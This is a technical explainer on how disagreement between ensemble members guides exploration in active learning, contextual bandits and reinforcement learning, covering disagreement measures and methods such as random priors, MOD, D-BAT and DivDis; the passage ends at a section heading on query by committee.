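# Using disagreement between ensemble members to explore, from active learning and contextual bandits to multi-step reinforcement learning

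## What does disagreement between models reveal?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, fitted to the same problem. When members disagree on a question, the data so far don't settle it, so a learner that can choose its own data has a reason to collect more there. Researchers use this disagreement to decide which examples an expert should label, which of several actions to try on a given occasion, and which parts of an unfamiliar environment to visit. Statisticians study a closely related problem called optimal experimental design.

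Suppose a thermometer shows 0 degrees at six in the morning, 1 degree at seven and 2 degrees at eight. A straight line passes through all three readings. So does every curve of the form $f(t) = t + c\,t(t-1)(t-2)$, where $t$ counts the hours since six, because the added term is zero at each reading. At half past seven, the curves with $c$ equal to 0, 0.1 and −0.1 give 1.50, 1.46 and 1.54 degrees, which are too close for an ordinary thermometer to tell apart. At eleven they give 5, 11 and −1 degrees. All three curves fit the first three readings equally well, but a fourth reading at eleven would rule out at least two of them.

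The terms used here come from *Interactive Machine Learning* (Jamieson and Jain, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington. A hypothesis is one candidate rule for turning inputs into outputs, here a single curve. The hypothesis class is the set of all candidates, here the curves for every value of $c$. The version space is the set of hypotheses still consistent with the data. After three readings it is the entire class, but a reading of 5 degrees at eleven would shrink it to the straight line. Realisability is the assumption that the true function is in the hypothesis class. If it holds and the observations contain no errors, the true function always stays in the version space. Wherever all the hypotheses in the version space agree, their answer is therefore correct, and another observation there would add nothing.

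An ensemble gives a weaker assurance because it contains only a few hypotheses, not the whole version space. Three curves with $c$ equal to 0, 0.01 and −0.01 would have spanned little more than a degree at eleven, even though the curve that gives 11 degrees fits the readings just as well.

Real thermometers also jitter, so we need to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from noise. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. Noise is randomness in outcomes that remains however much data the learner gathers, and the literature calls the resulting uncertainty aleatoric. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. For example, the temperature variation caused by passing clouds is noise for a model whose only input is the time of day, but a model that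 also receives cloud cover can learn to predict it.

Some errors fit neither category. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to imitate engineering simulations of airflow and car crashes. The same input to these simulations always produces the same output, so the data contain no noise. The predictions can still be inaccurate because the network does not reproduce every feature of the simulation, and ensemble members can share that error without disagreeing.

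### Three measures of disagreement

For numerical predictions the usual measure is the variance. If $f_i(x)$ is the prediction of member $i$ for input $x$, and $\bar f(x)$ is the average over the $N$ members, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

For the three temperature curves, the disagreement is about 0.0009 squared degrees at half past seven and 24 at eleven. When each prediction is a list of numbers, as in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019), the formula uses the squared distance from the average prediction instead of the squared difference. The formula doesn't use the outcome at $x$, so a learner can compute the disagreement before taking the measurement.

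Disagreement is also distinct from noise. If every ensemble member learns to predict a fair coin from a thousand tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, each will predict something near 0.5. The variance between their predictions will then be close to zero, even though each prediction is still off by about 0.5 on every toss. Pathak and colleagues conclude that a learner rewarded for large prediction errors would keep returning to the coin, whereas a reward for variance would fade.

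Classifiers choose between categories, so one can count their votes instead. Let $v_c$ be the share of members whose most probable class is $c$. The vote entropy is

$$-\sum_c v_c \log_2 v_c ,$$

which is 0 bits when all members vote alike and 0.97 bits when three of five choose one class and two another. Counting votes throws away the members' confidence. If one member puts the chance of rain at 51 per cent and another at 49, their votes are opposed and the vote entropy is 1 bit, the most that two classes allow, though the forecasts hardly differ. Forecasts of 55 and 99 per cent count as unanimous.

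Mutual information keeps the confidence. It rests on the entropy of a member's whole prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. With $p_i$ for the probabilities that member $i$ gives and $\bar p$ for their average, the mutual information is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i),$$

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members. For the forecasts of 51 and 49 per cent it is about 0.0003 bits, and for 55 and 99 per cent about 0.24.

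Two pairs of forecasters show why the subtraction matters. In the first pair, both members put the chance of rain at 0.5. In the second, one member puts it at 0 and the other at 1.

| | Predictions 0.5 and 0.5 | Predictions 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 1 bit |
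| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.25 |
| Vote entropy | depends on the rule for ties | 1 bit |

If both models in a pair predict 0.5, the day's weather can't favour either one. If one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, the weather will prove one of them wrong, so more data is useful only for this second pair. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so it can't distinguish them. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies this measure of disagreement to galaxy classification, calls the second case "confident disagreement".

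*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) derives the formula from how much an observation would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. For an ensemble with equally likely members, this is uncertainty about which member is right. Before the observation, it is 1 bit for either pair of forecasters. Afterwards, it is still 1 bit for the pair that agreed and 0 for the pair that disagreed, so the reductions are 0 and 1 bit, exactly the mutual information in the table. The two calculations always match because mutual information is symmetric, meaning the outcome carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the outcome. The formula takes much less computation because it needs only the current predictions, while computing the reduction directly requires updating the model for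 every possible answer to every candidate question.

The same quantity is also the average divergence of the members from their consensus. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that in this form it is the score used in query by committee, an early method of active learning. Unlike this interpretation, the Bayesian one requires the model's parameters to be random, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes. A few trained networks can be used in place of draws from a probability distribution over parameters, but they may not resemble such draws.

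Variance splits in the same way. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a version for class probabilities, in which the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome equals the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures noise, plus the variance of the $p_i$, which measures disagreement. Both pairs of forecasters have a total variance of 0.25, which is all noise for the pair that agrees and all disagreement for the other.

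The variance of the members' averages and the mutual information differ when predictions have the same average but different shapes. Suppose one member predicts 5 degrees at eleven o'clock with certainty, and another gives −1 and 11 equal probability. Both predictions average 5 degrees, so the variance of their averages is zero. Yet one reading would reveal which member is right, so the mutual information is 1 bit. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends mutual information because it depends on the whole shape of each prediction.

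Mutual information has weaknesses of its own, especially in small ensembles. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can never exceed the logarithm of the number of members or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Two members can therefore register at most 1 bit of disagreement, even over a thousand classes. When the members are nearly certain, the formula also makes disagreement look small beside noise. If one of two members gives an event no chance and the other gives it 1 per cent, the average entropy, which measures noise, is about 0.04 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.005. The formula produces this gap whatever the true source of the uncertainty, so comparing the two numbers means little in that range.

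What a disagreement score measures also depends on what we treat as the predictor. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that a quantity is not epistemic just because it has the form of a mutual information. If the predictor is the whole ensemble, its epistemic uncertainty is how much its prediction would change with a different training set. The members can disagree widely even when their average would barely change.

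### Measuring, training for and seeking disagreement

Writers may use "maximising disagreement" to mean quite different things. Measuring disagreement means calculating it from the members' predictions, without changing the models or the data. Training for disagreement means changing how the members are trained so that they differ where data are missing. Seeking disagreement means choosing inputs, actions or states because the members differ on them, which changes the data the learner gets.

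Building an ensemble, measuring its disagreement and searching for disagreement are separable activities. Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish the method that produces an ensemble from the measure that summarises it, and note that most methods work with most measures, so one can switch from variance to mutual information without retraining. Tangsali and colleagues describe an engineer who only measures disagreement, using the uncertainty of a predicted airflow to decide whether a design needs a full simulation. If the engineer instead chose designs to simulate in order to improve the network, the same measure would guide a search for disagreement.

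Pathak and colleagues train five networks to predict what an agent will observe after an action. The networks start from different random parameters and train on different resamples of the data, which keeps them diverse. The variance of their predictions measures their disagreement, and the agent learns to act where that variance is high. Training the networks reduces disagreement wherever the agent has been, while the agent learns to seek out more of it. If the agent explores badly, the networks may be too alike, variance may be a poor measure of their disagreement, or the agent may never reach the places where they differ.

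Having members that are too alike is the most awkward of these faults, because the predictions don't reveal it. The case for using disagreement starts from the idea that members should agree in a region where they have all trained on plenty of data, but they can also agree where they have little or none. Three straight lines fitted to the same morning's thermometer readings will agree at eleven o'clock, at midnight and a week later, because lines that pass through the same points can't differ anywhere. Agreement shows that the members have enough data only if they could have differed without it. Separately trained neural networks have far more freedom to differ than lines do, but they too may agree by chance far from the data.

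Tangsali and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that an ensemble's disagreement "contains no explicit comparison with the training inputs". They contrast ensembles with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends directly on the distance between a new input and reference points learned in training. A Gaussian process can still fail to flag an unfamiliar input if the network that feeds it maps that input to features like those of the training data.

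The two forecasters who both gave 0.5 may have studied years of records and found that it rains on half of such days, or they may have studied nothing and defaulted to 0.5. The mutual information is zero in both cases. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites work from 2023 that proves a general form of this problem, that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. We can therefore conclude that the pair needs no more data only if their agreement came from evidence.

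More data will not always expose a false agreement, either. Temperatures rise and fall over a day, so the true function is not a straight line and realisability fails. If all three lines are refit to readings from the whole day, they will still coincide, but their predictions will be wrong for most hours.

### What the learner controls

What a learner can choose determines which disagreements it can act on. A hospital can illustrate all three settings.

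| | Active learning | Contextual bandit | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Choosing which stored scans a radiologist should label | Choosing one drug for the patient who has just come in | Choosing treatments over a long illness |
| What the learner chooses | The input | The action, in a context it did not choose | A sequence of actions |
| What it observes | The label of that input | The reward of that action only | A reward and the next state, at each step |
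| What the choice affects | Its own data | Its own data and the present reward | Both of these, and every later state |
| What members may predict | Labels | Rewards | Next states, or total future reward |

Active learning offers the most direct way to resolve disagreement. If the ensemble members differ over one scan in a stored collection, the learner can ask for that scan's label immediately. Labels take money or time to obtain, so the natural measure of performance is how many the learner needs to reach a given accuracy, and wrong predictions during training do no further harm.

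In a contextual bandit the learner has to take the contexts as they come, and each experiment is also a real decision. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each context. Jamieson and Jain define its value $V(\pi)$ as the average reward that policy $\pi$ would earn over the contexts that occur. Regret is the reward lost by comparison with always acting on the best policy in some set $\Pi$. Over $T$ rounds, with $\pi_t$ for the policy used in round $t$, it is

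$$R_T = T\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(\pi_t)\Bigr].$$

Regret depends on the choice of $\Pi$. A learner can have low regret against the best single drug for everybody but high regret against the best drug for each kind of patient. Exploration can also add to regret. When the learner tries a drug because the ensemble members disagree about it, regret increases by whatever benefit a better drug would have added, and the learner never finds out what the other drugs would have done for that patient.

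A Markov decision process adds consequences. The learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy now assigns an action to each state, and possibly to each time step. The value function gives the total reward to expect from a state onwards. For a task of $H$ steps, a learner in state $s$ at step $h$ that follows policy $\pi$ can expect

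$$V^{\pi}_h(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi,\ s_h=s\Bigr],$$

where $r_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A companion function, written $Q^{\pi}_h(s,a)$, fixes the first action as well. Regret compares the total reward over many attempts at the task with what the best policy would have earned in the same number.

In multi-step reinforcement learning, the learner cannot directly select the input on which its models disagree, as it can in active learning. If that input is a state ten steps away, the learner has to choose ten actions that lead there, using models that may be wrong about any of the steps along the way.

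## How can models be trained to disagree on unfamiliar inputs?

Ordinary training rewards each neural network for fitting the data but doesn't constrain its predictions elsewhere. The networks in an ensemble can therefore agree by chance on inputs far from the data. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this uncertainty collapse in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*. They trained four small networks on points from two short stretches of a wavy curve, and the networks' predictions stayed close together to the left of the data. Uncertainty also collapsed in an ensemble of 120 networks.

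Four networks might agree on an unfamiliar input by chance, but 120 are unlikely to. Networks with the same architecture and training data tend to learn similar functions, and adding more members doesn't change that. According to *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), training biases each member towards whichever solution uses the most conspicuous feature of the data, a tendency called simplicity bias.

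*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the danger with a well-known parable. In it, the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it performed so well that researchers grew suspicious. They found that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

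Five networks that all classify tanks by the brightness of the photo would call an American tank in sunshine Soviet. If one of them classified by type of tank instead, it would disagree with the others, and a person could resolve the ambiguity by labelling the photo. Disagreement exposes an ambiguity in the data only if at least one member of the ensemble has learned each interpretation. Taylor and colleagues note the same requirement for "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which the learner asks for a label whenever its plausible hypotheses disagree. Training models to disagree is an attempt to find the interpretations that ordinary training misses.

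### Random starts, resampled data and random priors

The simplest methods leave the loss unchanged and start each network from different random parameters, or train each on its own bootstrap resample, a dataset drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. Jain and colleagues use only random initial parameters and random training order, because earlier work found that these perform about as well as resampling.

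Resampling can only reuse data that has already been collected. If every reward so far has been zero, every resample contains only zero rewards, and all the ensemble members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) concludes that an ensemble needs a source of uncertainty other than the data.

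One remedy is to build each ensemble member from two networks, a random prior function $p_k$ whose parameters stay fixed and a trainable network $f_k$. The member's prediction is the sum $f_k(x)+p_k(x)$, and training adjusts $f_k$ until this sum fits the data. Where data are plentiful, $f_k$ cancels the differences between the priors, so the members agree. Elsewhere, training doesn't force $f_k$ to cancel those differences, so the members can still disagree.

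For straight lines this procedure gives exactly the right amount of disagreement. Suppose the true relation is a line through the origin, our prior belief about its slope has mean 0 and variance 1, and each reading carries noise of variance 1. Each member draws a prior slope $p$ from that belief and adds fresh noise of variance 1 to its own copy of each reading. It then fits an extra slope $a$. For one reading at $x=1$, with the noisy copy $\tilde y$, the member minimises

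$$(\tilde y - p - a)^2 + a^2 .$$

The solution is $a=(\tilde y-p)/2$, which makes the member's total slope $(\tilde y+p)/2$, halfway between its prior and its reading. This slope has variance $(1+1)/4=1/2$ across members, which equals the posterior variance that Bayes' rule gives after one reading. After $n$ readings at $x=1$, both variances are $1/(n+1)$. A reading at $x=0$ carries no information about the slope, so the variance stays at 1. Osband and colleagues prove the match for all linear models with Gaussian priors and noise. For deep networks, they offer the linear case as a sanity check and rely on experiments.

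They also tried pulling each member's parameters towards a random draw instead of adding a random function. The two versions are equivalent for linear models, but the added function did significantly better in their reinforcement-learning experiments. A network has far more parameters than outputs, which may make it easier to express a prior belief through the outputs. With a separate prior function, the random starting parameters also no longer have to serve as the prior.

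*The Neural Testbed* (2021) compares methods on artificial data and finds that random priors are crucial for improving on plain ensembles at predicting several outcomes jointly. Its priors came from the same process that generated the data, an advantage seldom available in real problems. Far from the data, the spread of the members' predictions depends heavily on the spread of the priors, so practitioners have to choose the priors' shape and scale. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Li (2023) design the prior networks to be as different from each other as possible, and report faster learning than with random priors on classic control problems.

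Random priors would make five tank classifiers differ on unfamiliar pictures, but wouldn't ensure that any classifier sorted by type of tank, because random differences need not match any sensible interpretation of the data.

### Rewarding variance

A more direct approach puts disagreement into the loss. Negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in 1999, penalises members whose predictions deviate from the ensemble's average in the same direction. With $f_m$ for the prediction of member $m$ on a training input and $\bar f$ for the average over $M$ members, the penalty is

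$$\sum_{m}(f_m-\bar f)\sum_{m'\neq m}(f_{m'}-\bar f).$$

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the inner sum equals $-(f_m-\bar f)$. The total penalty is therefore $-M$ times the variance, and minimising it maximises the variance on the training inputs.

On those inputs variance competes with accuracy. For a true value $y$, the members' squared errors obey

$$\frac1M\sum_m (f_m-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(f_m-\bar f)^2 ,$$

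which means that their average error is the error of the average prediction plus the variance. If the loss refunds each unit of variance in full, only the average prediction has to be right. Two members that predict 0 and 10 for a true value of 5 then score as well as two that both predict 5, and with a larger refund they score better. Jain and colleagues raise a further objection, that rewarding variance at the training inputs may not affect inputs far away from them, where uncertainty collapse occurs.

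Their own method, Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), moves the reward to the entire input space. It minimises

$$L_{\text{in}}-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\bigl[\sigma^2(x)\bigr],$$

where $L_{\text{in}}$ is the members' average loss on the training data, $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of their predictions at $x$, and $Q$ is the uniform distribution over all possible inputs. At each step the program draws a batch of random inputs and computes the members' variance on them, which requires no labels. The uniform distribution is a hedge. If there are $N$ possible inputs, any other distribution gives at least one of them a probability below $1/N$, and that could be the very input that turns up later.

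Jain and colleagues also test three variants. MOD-in rewards variance only at the training inputs, much as negative correlation learning does. MOD-R gives more weight to random inputs that lie far from the training data. MOD-Adv first moves each random input a step towards lower variance, to find inputs where the members agree too closely. This extra step can double the computing time.

The size of $\gamma$ matters a great deal, as two straight lines can show. Suppose two models of the form $f(x)=bx$ have seen a single datum, $(0,0)$. Every slope fits it perfectly. The models pay an average penalty of $\lambda b^2$, which discourages steep slopes, and earn $\gamma$ times their variance at $x=2$. If their slopes are $b$ and $-b$, they predict $2b$ and $-2b$ there. The variance is $4b^2$, so the objective is

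$$\lambda b^2-4\gamma b^2=(\lambda-4\gamma)\,b^2 .$$

When $\gamma$ is below $\lambda/4$, the minimum is at $b=0$, and the models agree completely on an unfamiliar input. When $\gamma$ is above $\lambda/4$, the objective keeps decreasing as $b$ grows, so the models separate until they reach a bound on their outputs. If outputs must lie between −1 and 1, the models stop at $b=1/2$, where they predict 1 and −1. The output bound therefore determines how much the models disagree, and no value of $\gamma$ makes an intermediate $b$ the unique minimum.

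Jain and colleagues do bound the outputs of their networks, and they recommend the largest $\gamma$ that doesn't worsen the loss on held-out data. This rule can fail in the example of the two lines. If the held-out data were also at $x=0$, the lines would fit them equally well at every $\gamma$, so the loss could never show that $\gamma$ was too large. The rule works only if making the members disagree far from the data also makes them disagree near it. On the wavy curve, $\gamma=3$ kept the uncertainty low near the data and raised it elsewhere, whereas $\gamma=10$ made it large everywhere.

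A fixed $\gamma$ may also be insensitive to the amount of evidence. Suppose the readings are all zeros at $x=1$ instead. Each line then has a squared error of $b^2$, and the threshold for $\gamma$ rises to $(1+\lambda)/4$. Because MOD averages the loss over the data, 100 such readings give the same threshold as one. With random priors, the variance of the slope would be $1/2$ after one reading and $1/101$ after 100. The rule for choosing $\gamma$ is meant to compensate, since it tends to select smaller values as data accumulate.

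Jain and colleagues tested MOD with ensembles of four networks. Their largest experiment used 38 datasets, each recording how strongly one protein binds to about 32,000 short DNA sequences. The networks trained on only 300 sequences per protein. The researchers held out the strongest tenth of the binders for one test and the sequences made mostly of the bases G and C for another. In a separate experiment, the networks learned to estimate men's ages from 2,000 photographs in the IMDB-Wiki collection and were tested on photographs of the oldest tenth. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on the unfamiliar test inputs. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most.

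| Unfamiliar inputs | Plain ensemble | Negative correlation | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences with the strongest binding | 0.749 | 0.736 | 0.715 |
| DNA sequences rich in G and C | −0.694 | −0.681 | −0.701 |
| Photographs of the oldest men | 1.310 | 1.173 | 1.129 |

On unfamiliar inputs, MOD beat the plain ensemble for 26 of the 38 proteins when the test sequences were strong binders, but for only 20 when they were rich in G and C. On nine standard regression datasets from the UCI repository, with the highest 5 per cent of values held out, it did better on six and worse on wine quality, power-plant output and protein structure. By far the largest gain was on Boston house prices, where the score fell from 1.591 to 0.568. In the DNA and age experiments, MOD's average performance on familiar inputs did not get worse.

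Only one of the experiments used disagreement to collect data. It tested Bayesian optimisation, a search for the input with the highest output, which here was the DNA sequence that binds most strongly to a given protein. The learner began with 200 sequences and picked ten more in each of 30 rounds, preferring those with the highest sum of the mean and standard deviation of the members' predictions. MOD ended with a better sequence than the plain ensemble for 26 of the 38 proteins, and a better one than negative correlation learning for 20, just over half. Jain and colleagues report combined p-values of 0.003 and 0.001 respectively. Their method of combining p-values can give a small result when a few proteins show large gains, so the second figure doesn't mean that MOD usually does better than negative correlation learning.

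### Disagreeing about unlabelled examples

Uniformly random inputs are of little help in the tank example. Nearly all random arrangements of pixels look like static, and two networks can disagree about static while both sort real photographs by brightness. A collection of real photographs in which brightness and type of tank aren't correlated would separate the networks, and these photographs don't need labels.

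D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, uses outside examples of this kind. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one model in the ordinary way, then train a second on the same labelled data with an added term for each unlabelled outside input. With two classes, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities that the models give to one of them, the term is

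$$-\log\bigl[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\bigr].$$

The bracket is the probability that the models' answers differ when we sample each answer from its model's prediction. When the first model gives 0.9, the term is 1.71 if the second also gives 0.9 and 0.20 if it gives 0.1. The second model therefore gets the lowest loss by disagreeing with the first on the outside inputs while matching the labels on the training data. D-BAT trains the models in turn because training both at once proved unstable.

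The argument for D-BAT is based on the worst case. Suppose that some function gives the right answer on both the training data and the outside inputs. We don't know which function it is, but it must be one of those that fit the training data. The first model's error on the outside inputs therefore can't exceed its disagreement there with whichever of these functions disagrees with it most. D-BAT trains the second model to approximate that function. If the two models disagree widely, the first might be badly wrong.

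In the tank example, the first model sorts by brightness, so it calls a sunny American tank Soviet and a cloudy Soviet tank American. A second model that contradicts it on both will give the right answers, and it can do so while still fitting the labelled pictures by sorting by type of tank. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for two yes-or-no features that predict the label equally well. The proof requires outside inputs for which the two features predict different labels.

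Their experiment with coloured digits closely resembles the parable. In the training images, each handwritten digit had its own colour, so colour and shape predicted the label equally well. In the test images, the colours were random. An ordinary network classified 12.3 per cent of the test images correctly, little better than guessing among ten digits, while the better of two D-BAT models classified 90.2 per cent correctly. The outside images were unlabelled examples from the test distribution. In a second version, the networks were trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the outside images showed 5 to 9 in random colours. Accuracy still rose from 27.1 to 90.1 per cent.

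Outside images helped less when they did not come from the test distribution. In one task, each training image paired a digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and in the test only the photograph predicted the label. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent with outside images from the test distribution, but only to 58.0 per cent with images of other objects, such as frogs and cats. On Office-Home, a set of everyday-object images, D-BAT made almost no difference to a single model's accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails if outside images are easy to tell apart from training images, because the second model can then copy the first on familiar images and contradict it on outside ones without learning any new feature of the objects.

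Lee and colleagues' DivDis measures diversity differently, because opposite answers don't have to come from different features. A classifier that calls every bright picture American relies on brightness just as much as one that calls every bright picture Soviet. DivDis trains a single network with several output layers, called heads, each acting as an ensemble member. All the heads fit the labelled data, and DivDis minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs. Here mutual information measures how well we could guess one head's answers from another's, so a low value means diversity. When mutual information is used to score a single input, by contrast, a high value means disagreement.

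Suppose that head A labels four outside pictures Soviet, Soviet, American, American. The table compares three possible partners.

| Second head's answers | Share of pictures on which it differs from A | Mutual information with A |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, Soviet, American, American | 0 | 1 bit |
| American, American, Soviet, Soviet | 1 | 1 bit |
| Soviet, American, Soviet, American | 0.5 | 0 bits |

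Only the answers in the last row are independent of A's, as we would expect if that head used an unrelated feature. A head that labelled every picture Soviet would also have no mutual information with A, so DivDis includes an optional penalty that keeps the proportions of each head's answers near an expected value. When only one function fits the training data well, the heads don't diverge.

Lee and colleagues then choose between the heads by requesting labels for the inputs on which they disagree most, typically 16 labels for two heads. In tests where a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four such labels outperformed two methods that retrained a network with 128 labels. DivDis works only if one of the heads has already learned the right feature.

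Unfamiliar inputs are often mixed with familiar ones. A hospital's unlabelled X-rays from one week may include some from patients with a new disease and many more from patients with known ones. If the members learned to disagree about the whole batch, they would raise false alarms about known diseases. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, train members to disagree only about the new disease. They give the entire batch a different made-up label for each member, perhaps "pneumonia" for one and "healthy" for another, and train each member on its version of the batch together with the correctly labelled X-rays.

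The method depends on the order in which a network learns. For most X-rays of known diseases, the made-up label conflicts with the labels of many similar images, and networks tend to fit such examples late. X-rays of the new disease don't have this conflict, so each member soon learns its own made-up label for them. The researchers stop training when accuracy on separate labelled images peaks, before the members have learned the wrong labels for known diseases. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a simple network when the data fall into clear clusters.

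They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with five classes as known and five as new. A random new image had a 0.89 chance of showing more disagreement than a random known one, compared with a corresponding score of 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the figures were 0.81 and 0.78. The new test images came from the same classes as those in the unlabelled batch, so the members had already trained on similar images. The test therefore didn't measure how the ensemble would respond to a kind of novelty missing from the batch.

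### The accuracy cost of forced disagreement

Suitable outside images can be hard to find, especially for a training set as varied as ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, do without them. Their method rewards members for disagreeing about training images that the ensemble finds difficult, using the same disagreement term as D-BAT. Each image's reward has the weight

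$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on image $n$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the current batch. An image with twice the average loss has weight 1 when the average is 2, and weight 4 once the average has fallen to 0.5. The reward for disagreement is therefore weak early in training, when a high loss says little about how difficult an image is. To save computing time, the program compares one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of each network.

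When the researchers combined the predictions of five members trained this way, the ensemble correctly classified 48.7 per cent of ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renderings of familiar objects. A single network classified 44.7 per cent correctly. Disagreement also helped to identify images from outside the training classes. For photographs of unfamiliar plants, the detection score was 0.977, on the same scale that Țifrea and colleagues use, compared with 0.969 for the best ordinary ensemble. This small gain came with a drop in accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs, from 85.5 to 82.9 per cent.

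The version that was best at detecting corrupted photographs was far less accurate, at 1.0 per cent. Its five members gave five different answers to practically every normal photograph. It could still detect corruption because the members' predictions were slightly more diverse on corrupted photographs than on normal ones. As Rubinstein and colleagues increased the weight on disagreement, diversity jumped over a limited range of weights, much as it does for the two lines.

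Disagreement on familiar inputs limits accuracy, because two members that give different classes to the same photograph can't both be right. If each is right on 99 per cent of photographs, they can differ on at most 2 per cent, and if each is right on 85 per cent, they can differ on at most 30 per cent. Five members that always give five different answers can't average more than 20 per cent accuracy. So the more accurate the networks become on familiar inputs, the less they can disagree there without making new errors. Diversity can also harm performance when members learn value functions from shared experience, an effect researchers call the curse of diversity.

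Difficult training images also aren't always unfamiliar. An image may have a high loss because its label is wrong or because it fits two classes. Rubinstein and colleagues show a picture labelled "cowboy hat" that could just as well be labelled "comic book". If members learn to disagree about such a picture, their disagreement reflects noise, and a learner that uses it to explore would collect data that can't resolve it.

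Accuracy can fall only slightly when the members disagree only about outside inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four on half the classes of CIFAR-10, using images from the other half as outside inputs. D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2 per cent, compared with 92 for an ordinary ensemble. On images from a different collection, most of D-BAT's predictions had a confidence below 0.7, whereas the ordinary ensemble's confidence was often above 0.9.

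Forced disagreement can also reduce accuracy without producing many new interpretations of the data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of 100 networks on simple shapes whose colour, orientation, size and outline all predicted the label perfectly. For the outside images, they used either real pictures with other combinations of these features or pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The generator had seen only the original combinations, but it produced some new ones if the researchers stopped its training after its pictures became clear enough to be useful and before it started reproducing the original combinations.

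Without a reward for disagreement, all 100 networks relied on colour and their average accuracy was 100 per cent. When Scimeca and colleagues tried five kinds of reward with each set of outside images, average accuracy on familiar images fell to between 73 and 92 per cent. Any of the four features would have predicted those labels perfectly, so switching to a different feature doesn't explain the loss. At least 84 per cent of the networks in every ensemble still relied on colour.

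The results for faces were worse. In the face photographs, the label matched both pale skin and an oval face, and every ordinary network relied on skin. Training with generated outside images and DivDis's measure of diversity kept average accuracy at 86 per cent, but every network still relied on skin. The ensemble has the same defect as five tank classifiers that all sort by brightness. Its members could disagree on an unfamiliar photograph, but none of them would be relying on the oval face instead.

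## How well does disagreement choose which data to label?

Even when an ensemble's members cover the plausible interpretations of the data, it takes labels to settle which one is right. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) gives the example of sorting web pages into news and everything else. A crawler can collect millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read each page to label it. A passive learner gets labels for pages picked at random, while an active learner picks the pages itself, aiming to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels.

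In the best cases, choosing points by disagreement saves most of the labelling. Suppose 1,000 points lie in order on a line, and all the points before some threshold are negative and the rest are positive. The threshold can fall before any of the points or after the last one, so there are 1,001 hypotheses. Labelling the middle point rules out about half of them. Labelling the middle point of the remaining stretch halves them again, and ten labels are always enough to leave a single hypothesis, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. The learner can then infer the other 990 labels. No method can beat bisection here in the worst case. As Jamieson and Jain point out, a yes-or-no answer isn't guaranteed to remove more than half of the hypotheses, so any learner may need $\log_2|H|$ labels to single out one hypothesis from a class of size $|H|$.

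### Query by committee

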